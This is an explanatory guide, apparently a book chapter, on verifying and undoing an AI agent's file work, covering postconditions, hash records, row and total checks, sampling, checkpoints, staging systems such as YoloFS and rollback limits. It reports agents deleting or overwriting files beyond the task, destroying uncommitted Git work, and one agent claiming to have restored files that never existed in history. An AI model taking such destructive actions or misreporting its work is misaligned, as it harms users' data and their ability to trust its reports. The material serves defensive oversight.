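The user should write the postconditions before the agent starts, because some of them compare the files with their earlier state, which nobody can record after the agent has changed them. Writing them first also keeps the agent's mistakes from influencing the checks. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), five language models wrote tests for programming tasks. Tests written before the code found 25% of the faults in the programs, while tests written after faulty code found about 14%. The researchers chose faults that were hard to spot, so crude errors should be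 easier to find.

### Precondition, command and postcondition

In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a program should do:

P {Q} R

If the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when it finishes. For the merge of the twelve monthly files:

- P: the folder contains twelve files with the same columns in the same order, and neither `merged.csv` nor `archive` exists yet.
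- Q: the agent runs its commands.
- R: `merged.csv` has one header line and contains every row exactly as often as the originals do, `archive` contains the unchanged originals, and nothing else has changed.

Hoare wanted to prove from a program's text that it would always work. A user who doesn't know which commands the agent will choose can't do that, but can check a single run by testing whether the precondition P holds before it and the postcondition R holds after it.

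People most often forget the last part of R. An agent that merges the files perfectly but also deletes `budget.xlsx` satisfies every condition about the merge. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1993), in *"...And Nothing Else Changes": The Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, found that specifications in this style become long and cumbersome because they can't easily express that a procedure changes nothing else. They linked this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of stating what an action leaves unchanged.

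A simple way to check the files is to record all of them before and after the run, apply the permitted changes to the first record, and compare the result with the second. The two should match, and any unexpected change will make them differ.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly requires that when an agent operates an app through the screen, the requested change is visible and protected items still have their old values. It also requires evidence that the agent made the change, because an agent could otherwise claim credit for something that was already true. For example, a `merged.csv` left over from an earlier attempt would pass a test that only checks whether the file exists.

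### Recording every file before and after

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the chance that an accidental change leaves the hash the same is about one in 10⁷⁷. This Python script records the path, size and hash of every file in a folder:

```python
import hashlib, json, sys
from pathlib import Path

folder, output = Path(sys.argv[1]), sys.argv[2]
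files = {}
for p in folder.rglob("*"):
    if p.is_file():
        data = p.read_bytes()
        name = p.relative_to(folder).as_posix()
        files[name] = [len(data), hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()]
Path(output).write_text(json.dumps(files, indent=1))
```

Suppose the monthly files are in a folder called `reports`. The user saves the script as `record.py` somewhere the agent can't write, and runs `python record.py reports before.json` there before the agent starts. When the agent has finished, the user runs it again with `after.json`. A second script applies the permitted moves to the first record and prints every path that doesn't match:

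```python
import json

before = json.load(open("before.json"))
after = json.load(open("after.json"))

expected = dict(before)
for month in range(1, 13):
    name = f"2025-{month:02}.csv"
    expected["archive/" + name] = expected.pop(name)

for path in sorted(expected.keys() | after.keys()):
    if expected.get(path) != after.get(path):
        print(path)
```

After a correct merge, it prints only `merged.csv`, which is new. That one line confirms that the archived copies are identical to the originals, that the originals have left their old place, and that nothing else in the folder has changed. Other results point to particular mistakes:

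- If it also prints `merge.py`, the agent left its script behind.
- If it prints nothing, the agent never wrote `merged.csv` or left an old version untouched.
- After the `mv` loop that overwrote eleven monthly files, it prints 14 paths: `merged.csv`, a stray file called `archive`, and the twelve copies that should be in the archive.

These records show what happened to the files regardless of the exit status. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) hashed files before and after each of seven actions. One command returned 0, the success code, without changing anything, and another returned 7, a failure code, after changing a file. The harness's own list of changed files may also be incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harness that tracks edits made with its built-in tools but not the same edits made through the shell.

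The comparison is most useful when the user decides in advance which changes to allow. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a summary of all file changes after each command. In one test, a command changed `settings.yaml` and another file, side effects that the researchers had planted. The agent saw the changes, read both files, and decided that the changes "appear to be expected validation fixes".

The records cover only the chosen folder. When the script that followed junctions deleted 48,218 live project files, a record of the mirror alone would have missed the deletions. The checking script above also ignores permissions and empty folders. On a Mac, it may list a harmless `.DS_Store` file that the system added when the user opened the folder.

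### Comparing the rows

The hashes can't show whether `merged.csv` has the right contents, because it has no earlier version. The next script, run inside `reports`, compares every row with the archived originals:

```python
import csv
from collections import Counter

def read(path):
    with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        header, *rows = csv.reader(f)
    return header, Counter(map(tuple, rows))

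originals = Counter()
for month in range(1, 13):
    header, rows = read(f"archive/2025-{month:02}.csv")
    originals += rows

merged_header, merged = read("merged.csv")
print("same header:", merged_header == header)
print("missing rows:", (originals - merged).total())
print("extra rows:", (merged - originals).total())
```

`Counter` counts how often each row occurs. A correct merge gives `True` and two zeros. If the agent read February twice and skipped March, the script reports 5,000 missing and 5,000 extra rows, provided the two months have no rows in common. One altered amount gives one missing and one extra row. The script reads every value as text, so it would also detect a change from `00217` to `217`.

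This test works only if all twelve files have the same header line. Suppose the customer and invoice columns are swapped in April's file. An agent that joins the files without rearranging the columns puts April's values under the wrong headings but passes the test. If the agent rearranges April's columns correctly, it fails, with 5,000 missing and 5,000 extra rows. The user should therefore compare the twelve header lines before the agent starts.

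### Totals, keys and types

Many jobs change rows on purpose, for example by adding a region or removing cancelled orders. A complete comparison may then be impossible, but the user can compare summaries. Suppose each row has an invoice number, a five-digit customer number and an amount:

```python
import csv, re
from decimal import Decimal

def summary(paths):
    rows = []
    for path in paths:
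        with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
            rows += csv.DictReader(f)
    return {
        "rows": len(rows),
        "total": sum(Decimal(r["amount"]) for r in rows),
        "repeated invoices": len(rows) - len({r["invoice"] for r in rows}),
        "bad customer numbers": sum(
            not re.fullmatch(r"\d{5}", r["customer"]) for r in rows),
    }

print(summary([f"archive/2025-{m:02}.csv" for m in range(1, 13)]))
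print(summary(["merged.csv"]))
```

For the merge, the script should print two identical lines. For a job that removes 40 cancelled orders, the row counts should differ by 40. If a stray header line is in the data, the script stops with an error because the word "amount" isn't a number.

Such tests are standard practice. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, lists counts, distinct values and tests for unique keys among the tools' functions. In *Zero-Scan Data Quality* (2026), simple measures such as column sums, averages and counts of zeros make up 8–17% of the rules in live use.

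Every check has a blind spot:

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Path, size and hash of every file | An altered file elsewhere in the folder | A wrong value in a new file |
| Row count | March is missing | February occurs twice and March is missing |
| Column total | February occurs twice and March is missing, unless their totals are equal | Two rows have swapped amounts |
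| Repeated keys | A join has doubled an invoice | An invoice is missing |
| Column types | A customer number has lost its leading zeros | A valid customer number is in the wrong row |
| Hashes of archived copies | A copy is cut short | An original was damaged before the first record |
| List of changed paths | The agent deleted an unrelated file | The agent changed the right file in the wrong way |

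If an agent swaps the amounts of a €40 invoice and a €400 invoice, the total stays the same although both amounts are wrong. Separate totals for each customer reveal the swap unless both invoices belong to the same customer. If the row order is fixed, the check can instead multiply each amount by its row number and add the results. Swapping the amounts aᵢ and aⱼ in rows i and j changes this sum by (i − j)(aⱼ − aᵢ), which is zero only if the amounts are equal.

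A value can also have the right type but be meaningless. In tests of a data-processing system, Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, traced 18 failures to placeholders such as 9999.99, which stand for missing measurements but were used in calculations as real numbers. Printing each column's smallest and largest values would expose most of these placeholders.

The choice of rules can matter more than their number. *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) tried a basic set of rules on 16 faults in a data pipeline. The basic set caught all four faults in the keys, none of the six in the meaning of values, and three of six in a mixed group. An expanded set caught all 16, whether a person wrote the additional rules alone or with a language model's help.

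### How many rows to look at

A program can test all 60,000 rows in about a second, so sampling makes little sense for counts and totals. Sampling is useful when a person has to judge each row, for example when an agent has labelled customer comments as complaints or praise.

If a share f of the rows is bad and the user looks at n rows chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad row is

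1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Rows examined | 1% bad | 0.1% bad | 0.01% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | About 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one bad row, a random sample needs about 3/f rows, where f is the share of rows that are bad. That is about 300 rows if 1% are bad and 3,000 if 0.1% are. Finding no errors in 300 rows doesn't show that the file is clean. At the 95% confidence level, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 600 bad rows in `merged.csv`.

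The formula applies only to a random sample of rows, and the first ten lines of a file, which agents often print, are not a random sample. If all 600 bad rows come from December, they are near the end of the file, so the first ten lines won't include any of them.

It also assumes that the user recognises every bad row. If they notice only a share d of the bad rows they see, the chance of finding an error falls to 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ. When 1% of rows are bad, someone who checks 300 rows but overlooks half of the bad ones has a 77.8% chance of finding an error, instead of 95.1%.

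### Systems with built-in checks

In Khurana's system, ADP-MA, language models write the steps of a data-processing job, and a separate monitor checks the result of each step against fixed rules. The monitor warns if a step removes at least 30% of the rows, if the number of rows grows at least fivefold, or if the share of empty values rises by 20 percentage points. ADP-MA also tries each step on 10, 100 and 1,000 rows before running it on the full data.

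In one task, the system had to average a measure of magnetic disturbance from three files of 8,760 hourly readings. The files had no header line, so pandas took the first row of data as column names. The merge then matched the wrong columns and produced 260 times as many rows as it should have, without raising an error. The monitor detected the growth at the stage with 100 rows, and the next version of the step was correct.

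These thresholds suit jobs where nobody knows the right number of rows in advance. They would not catch a merge that skipped March and lost only 8.3% of the rows, or a join that turned 1,000 orders into 1,050. A user who knows the exact count can catch both errors by testing for it. ADP-MA also sets such rules for individual steps, such as requiring the number of rows to stay the same.

*TABCLEAN* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests a table-cleaning program before using it on the whole table. A person first corrects a small sample of rows, and language models then write a program to make the same kinds of corrections. The program must keep the columns, the row order and the number of rows, and may change only values that match a specified pattern. TabClean compares the program's output with the corrected sample cell by cell and keeps the best version that passes its safety tests.

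For a table of 200,000 tax records, 150 corrected rows were enough for the program to make 118,150 correct repairs in the remaining rows. It damaged no correct values and missed about 2,900 errors. But the sample has to be large enough to contain the errors. For a hospital table of 1,000 rows, the repairs scored 0.87 out of 1 with 150 corrected rows, but only 0.13 with a random 1% sample, which was ten rows. The score combines how many repairs were correct with how many of the errors they covered.

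One repair to the tax table removed leading zeros from ZIP codes, changing `00627` to `627`. The benchmark counted this as correct because its clean version of the table omits those zeros. But US ZIP codes have five digits, so the same change would damage the data for anyone using it to mail letters. A cell-by-cell test is therefore reliable only if its expected values are right.

For calculations, the method behind a result also needs checking. Dutta and Moharir propose that an agent write an execution contract before it queries any data. For average revenue per customer, the contract would list the tables, the column that joins them, the filters (such as one that excludes trial accounts), the grouping and the formula. A program can then check the query for each of these. By default, the agent shouldn't see data values before it commits to a method, because a plausible result could make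 a wrong method look right.

Contracts made no clear difference in the test. Of the 24 correct answers from queries with a contract, 11 failed the method check, compared with 11 of 20 from direct queries. The 95% intervals for these failure rates overlap widely, at 26% to 67% with a contract and 32% to 77% for direct queries. Some of the failures were probably false alarms, because the checker can reject a valid query that is worded differently from the reference.

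If the agent has written a script, the user can also check the files without a contract by running the script again on a fresh copy of the originals and comparing the hashes of the new files with those of the agent's files. A difference means the output depends on something besides the script and the data, such as a correction the agent made by hand. The test won't catch a mistake in the script, such as a wrong filter, because each run repeats it.

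### Postconditions for single actions

Other researchers test a postcondition after each action. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a Hoare-style contract, which states what must be true before and after the tool runs, and accepts the tool's result only if the postcondition holds. With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 35.5%, 45.5% and 90.0% of the tasks in three groups, while the best alternative completed 30.0%, 39.4% and 85.0%. ToolGate also selects tools differently, so the contracts may not account for the whole gain.

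A postcondition has to test the intended content. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give the example of an agent that records an invoice. A check that only looks for a new row will pass even if the amount is missing. Their check compares the invoice number and amount without changing any data, so an agent can repeat it safely.

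The check can also return "unknown" when a change may not be visible yet. In a simulation, an agent that ran this check before repeating an action caused far fewer duplicate actions than one that just tried again. The same result would be useful for a shared folder that takes a minute to synchronise, where a missing `merged.csv` may not have synced yet.

*StateAct* (2026) uses a separate checker when the agent tries to finish. The checker receives the original request and access to the computer, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It has to find the requested file itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent created. For example, an agent couldn't pass by writing "60,000 rows verified" in a log. If the checker finds a fault, the agent gets up to three chances to correct it.

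### What checks cost

Running a check takes little time. ADP-MA's monitor took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in tasks that lasted 16 to 37 seconds on average, and the tests in the multi-layer study ran in about eight seconds. Deciding what to test takes most of the time. Correcting the sample for TabClean took a person one to two hours, which is reasonable for 200,000 records or a table that arrives every month, but too long for a list of 50 addresses.

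A check is worth its cost c if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, d is the share of errors the check finds, and L is the cost of an error that nobody notices. If one merge in 20 goes wrong, the check finds 90% of the errors and each would cost three hours to sort out later, the check is worth up to eight minutes per merge. The scripts above take longer than that to write the first time but only seconds to run each month after that. If the files exist nowhere else, L is so large that a check is worthwhile even if errors are rare.

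Asking a model to review the work is slower than applying fixed rules and can make the result worse. On 100 simple database questions, ADP-MA answered 61% correctly when a model criticised the plan, and 68% without that step. The criticism led to unnecessary changes that introduced new errors. Repeated runs of the full system varied by a few percentage points, so the true difference may be smaller.

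### When the check contains the same mistake

Many users will ask an agent to write the check. If the agent has misread the request, it may repeat the misreading in the test, as happens with agents' own tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) adds that people usually judge generated tests by whether they pass, which favors tests that share the program's mistake.

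Having an agent write the check in a new conversation helps, because it doesn't see the first agent's script. But if ambiguous wording in the request misled the first agent, it will mislead the second in the same way. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own checker, a separate program in a different language that follows the same written specification. The user can reduce this risk by supplying facts that the agent doesn't have to infer, such as "twelve files with 5,000 rows each" or the year's total from the accounting program.

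Reading a check is not a very reliable way to tell whether it is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers postconditions (statements of what should be true after a function runs) that a language model had written for short functions. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations made no overall difference, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident.

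A mistake of this kind is easy to make when checking the merged file against the original monthly files. A set ignores repeats, so the test `set(merged_rows) == set(original_rows)` passes even if the agent has added all of February twice.

Testing the check on files with known errors is more reliable. The user can copy a correct `merged.csv`, delete one row, and see whether the check fails. They can then do the same with a repeated row, a changed amount and two swapped amounts. If the check still passes, it misses that kind of error. This takes a few minutes, and the user doesn't need to understand the code.

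### Requests with no exact result

Some requests, such as "tidy this folder", have no single correct result. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for the lack of an easy way to decide whether an output is right. According to *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), the only way to find out may be to do the same work by hand or rely on someone's judgement.

Even then, parts of the result are testable. Tidying usually means moving and renaming, which changes paths but not contents. With the two records from `record.py` loaded as before, this line is true if every file still exists somewhere in the folder with its contents intact, and no new file has appeared:

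`sorted(before.values()) == sorted(after.values())`

| Request | A program can test that | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy this folder | Every file's hash still occurs as often as before | The new folders make sense |
| Delete duplicate photos | Every distinct hash still occurs exactly once | Two similar shots are both worth keeping |
| Convert these photos to JPEG | There is one readable JPEG of the same dimensions for each photo | The quality is good enough |
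| Correct the spelling in this report | All numbers are the same and in the same order | The corrections are right |
| Shorten this report | Every number in the short version also occurs in the original | The important points are still there |

The test for duplicate photos would detect the mistake of the agent that compared file names, because some of the deleted photos' hashes would no longer occur anywhere. The test for the shortened report can miss more errors, because a correct number can be used to describe the wrong thing.

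*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends machine checks where data has a clear structure and human judgement for what remains ambiguous. Once a program has confirmed that a tidied folder still contains every file, the user can browse the new folders without worrying about losses and simply move any file that is in the wrong place.

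## What can be undone, and what do staging and snapshots add?

If a check shows that March is missing from `merged.csv`, the agent can recreate the file from the originals. But if the `mv` loop has overwritten eleven of those originals, the user needs an earlier copy of them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the agent or user must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed version. The paper sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further step produces an acceptable equivalent), hard to recover, and irreversible. The same command can belong to different classes. For example, `rm budget.xlsx` is restorable if the user has a copy on another disk, and irreversible if no other copy exists.

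| Effect | What can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Change to a file whose last version is in Git | Git |
| Change to a file that Git ignores or doesn't track yet | A backup or copy |
| Change to a file outside the project | A backup or copy that includes that folder |
| Deletion with `rm` or a script | Git, a backup or a copy, because the file usually skips the trash |
| Update to a database on a server | The database's own backups, or a record of the old values |
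| Email or upload | Nothing, once someone has received it |
| Reading a secret key | Nothing, but the user can replace the key |

### Git, backups and copies

Git can restore any version of a file that someone has committed, or saved to the project's history. If an agent damages `budget.csv`, the command `git restore --source=HEAD budget.csv` brings back the last committed version. Later work isn't in the history, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents destroying such work with `git reset --hard` or `git clean`. In another report, an agent claimed to have restored files that nobody had ever committed.

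Many projects configure Git to ignore large files and files with passwords, so Git can't restore those either. An agent can also delete the Git history, as happened in the junction deletion. A recent copy on a remote server protects against that.

Git's undo commands can also remove the wrong commit. Waghmare and Sufi tested a common undo method that removes the latest commit on the branch. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

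Backups cover files that Git doesn't. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus while renumbering pages. The files were later recovered through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A synchronised folder doesn't always work as a backup, though, because it also synchronises deletions, and recovery then depends on how long the service keeps deleted files.

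Checking that a copy isn't empty before deleting the original can also prevent data loss. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent copied files from iCloud that were only empty placeholders on the computer. It then removed the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Comparing file sizes would have revealed the empty copies before the deletion.

Restoring an old copy can erase good work as well as the mistake. Suppose an agent damages one paragraph of a report, and a colleague then corrects another. If the user restores the version from before the agent's edit, the colleague's correction disappears. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of restoring short text files:

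- Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases with a later change.
- Restoring only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in all eight, but left the agent's mistake in place too.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved version, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the changes were in separate paragraphs. In the four where both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file alone.

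### What a sandbox leaves exposed

OpenAI says that Codex CLI's sandbox, by default, blocks network access and allows writes only in the active workspace. This would stop `rm -rf ~` from emptying a home directory outside the workspace. But if the twelve monthly files are in the workspace, the `mv` loop still destroys eleven of them.

Whether a container protects the user's files depends on how they get into it. If the user copies the monthly files into the container, nothing the agent does there affects the originals outside. If the user instead connects the real folder to the container, deleting a file inside the container deletes the real file. Users often connect the real folder because the results then appear in it straight away.

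### Checkpoints in current products

Several products save checkpoints, which are earlier versions of files that the user can return to. They differ in which changes they record.

Anthropic says that Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, which the `/rewind` command can restore. Claude Code keeps file versions for the latest 100 checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. GitHub's Copilot CLI also takes a snapshot at each prompt, but it relies on Git. Amazon's Kiro CLI keeps its checkpoints in a hidden Git repository, according to its documentation.

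| Product | What its maker says the checkpoints don't cover |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Changes by shell commands, most edits by sub-agents, most changes from outside the session, and files that are symbolic or hard links |
| Copilot CLI | Work outside a Git repository, or in one without any commits |
| Kiro CLI | Files outside the working directory, and any return to a checkpoint after the session ends |

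The first gap for Claude Code matters most for file work. Suppose the agent creates `merge.py` with its Write tool, runs it and then runs the faulty `mv` loop. `/rewind` can remove `merge.py`, but it can't restore any of the monthly files. Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's tools face the same limit. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* says the feature records changes made with three built-in editing tools. Zhong and colleagues attribute 65% of the damage in their reports to shell commands, so these checkpoints would miss most of it. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control.

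Zhong and colleagues compared six products in early 2026. Cursor had the same gap as Claude Code, and so did Copilot in the editor VS Code. Gemini CLI and OpenCode used hidden Git repositories, and Codex had no rollback feature. Codex does have a `/diff` command that shows changes for review, including files that Git isn't tracking yet, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*.

A product can undo file changes made by shell commands if it saves snapshots of the files. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent called OpenDev, which at first logged only the changes made by its own tools. It therefore missed side effects such as `npm install` rewriting a project file. OpenDev now also saves hidden Git snapshots, and its undo command restores files that differ from the last snapshot.

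### Staging and snapshots in YoloFS

Checkpoints save the old version of a file before the agent changes it, while staging leaves the real file unchanged until the user accepts the change. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages the changes made by every command an agent runs. A file system is the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, so every program has to go through it, including scripts that nobody has read.

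A merge of the twelve monthly files could go as follows. In the second step, the agent forgets to create the `archive` folder.

| Step | Action | Changes that YoloFS reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs a merge script | `merged.csv` created |
| 2 | The agent runs the `mv` loop | January to November deleted, December renamed to `archive` |
| 3 | The agent returns to the snapshot after step 1 | All twelve files are back |
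| 4 | The agent creates the folder and moves the files | `archive/` created, twelve files moved into it |
| 5 | The user reviews the result and commits it | The same changes, now in the real folder |

Until step 5, the real folder still contains the twelve originals and no `merged.csv`. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command changed. In step 2, the agent sees eleven deletions it didn't intend, where it would otherwise have seen only exit status 0 and no output. It can then go back to an earlier snapshot without asking anyone. The user can also reject everything in step 5. The agent can't commit its own changes, because YoloFS refuses that request from any program the agent has started.

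YoloFS does this without copying the whole disk. For each changed path, it records whether the path now points to new contents in the staging area, to an original file stored under another name, or to nothing. It can therefore rename a large file without copying it. After the faulty loop, `archive` points to the original December file, and the twelve old names point to nothing.

YoloFS also logs each change and marks the end of each command. To return to a snapshot, it uses the log to reconstruct what each path pointed to at that time. If the agent writes to a staged file again after a snapshot, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old contents.

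The log also keeps the abandoned steps, so an agent that goes back by mistake can return to where it was, and the user can see what went wrong. By contrast, ZFS, an older file system with snapshots, discards everything after the snapshot that the user restores.

Frequent snapshots don't have to slow the agent down much. In a test based on real changes to Linux, YoloFS ran about as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from taking 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. *Planarian* (2026) describes a different system that saves the agent's sandbox after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, this system added 1% to the running time, while full snapshots added 20%.

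### Permission for a path

Staging can undo a deletion, but it can't undo an agent reading a password. YoloFS therefore has to ask for permission before sensitive reads, and it asks about the file instead of the command. For example, a build script might try to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key for logging in to other computers. A normal approval prompt shows only the build command, which looks harmless. YoloFS pauses the script when it tries to open the key and asks the user whether to allow that read.

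A rule for a path covers every command that might reach that path, so an agent can't get around the rule by switching from `cat` to Python.

In YoloFS, each path can have one of five rules: allow everything, deny everything, allow only reading, ask before any access, or ask only before writing. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access. A rule for a folder applies to everything in it unless a file or subfolder has its own rule. The user can change the rules while the agent works, whereas changing the folders available in a Docker container means recreating the container.

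This reduced interruptions in the 112 routine tasks. Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, at nearly the same success rate. Answering the prompts still takes judgement, because a legitimate connection to a server may need the same private key as a malicious script, and the file path alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### The test with hidden damage

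Zhong and colleagues repeated their 11 tasks with hidden deletions and overwrites, running Claude Code's commands through YoloFS. Claude Code had previously let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the damage in the other three, but those changes were still staged, so the user could reject them. The agent had no extra instruction to look for destructive changes.

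In one of the eight, the user asked for a code formatter, a program that tidies code layout. The list of changes showed two rewritten source files and two deleted documentation files. The agent investigated, restored the earlier snapshot and only then read the script, which it called "a destructive script, not a legitimate formatter!"

In one of the three, a deployment script copied the source code to a folder called `staging` and then deleted the original `src` folder. The agent noted that `src` was gone but treated this as a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged this "safe and expected for a dependency installation". The third was the command that reset `settings.yaml` and another file. The agent took these changes for expected fixes.

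In all three, the damage resembled something the command might reasonably do. A formatter has no reason to delete documentation, but a deployment often moves files and an installation often writes settings. How easy the code was to read beforehand seems to have mattered less. The agent accepted the damage from a short, readable deployment script, but reversed the damage in both tasks that hid the deletion behind at least three levels of scripts.

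The test had only 11 tasks. Even if they were a random sample, eight successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects were also tiny, so an unexpected deletion stood out in the list of changes. A real build can create thousands of files, and one deletion would be much easier to overlook. YoloFS lets an agent both see changes and undo them, but the test didn't separate the two, so it is unclear how much an agent would gain from seeing the changes alone.

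### Returning to an earlier state in longer work

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much undo helps an agent finish a long job. The system restores the files and the conversation to an earlier point, and adds a note about what the failed attempt revealed. The test used 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements. After each submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent.

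| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was worse than not going back at all, presumably because the agent then works from an outdated description of the folder. For example, if the conversation returns to a point before the `mv` loop but the files don't, the agent will expect twelve monthly files where there is only one.

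One task shows why undoing a mistake can be better than repairing it. The agent had to catalogue a set of image files, including six that were deliberately faulty and had to stay faulty. It ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six with valid images. An agent that continued from there made new faulty files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so the task failed. An agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake but returned to the point just before it and completed the task.

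The benefit will probably be smaller without such precise feedback on failures, because the agent first has to notice that something is wrong. It was also smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, which means the agent completed about four more tasks.

### What rollback can't reverse

Rolling back files can't reverse what has already left the computer. If an agent emails `merged.csv` to an accountant and the user then rejects the staged changes, the accountant still has the file. Zhuang and colleagues state that AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. YoloFS likewise stages only changes to files.

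Databases often make changes permanent immediately. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that commits each update before it reports back, so a later `ROLLBACK` command couldn't undo the update. They could restore the old value only because they had recorded it first. The command they used to restore it also checked that the row hadn't changed since the update, so it wouldn't overwrite newer data.

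The final review also depends on the user's attention. In the deployment task, YoloFS lists `src` as deleted, but a user who commits without reading the list loses the folder anyway. A long list can cause the same fatigue as a long series of approval prompts. The user can make the review easier by running the postcondition tests on the staged files before committing them.

YoloFS runs only on Linux, while many people who want an agent to tidy a folder use Windows or a Mac. They can get much of the protection of staging by hand:

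1. Copy the folder, and check that the copy is complete.
2. Start the agent in the copy, with a sandbox that blocks writing anywhere else.
3. Compare the result with the original folder.
4. Replace the original only if the changes are right, and keep the old version for a while.

This gives the user one point to return to instead of a snapshot after every command. The sandbox in the second step matters because a copied folder can contain symbolic links or junctions that lead back to the live files, as the mirror in the junction deletion did.
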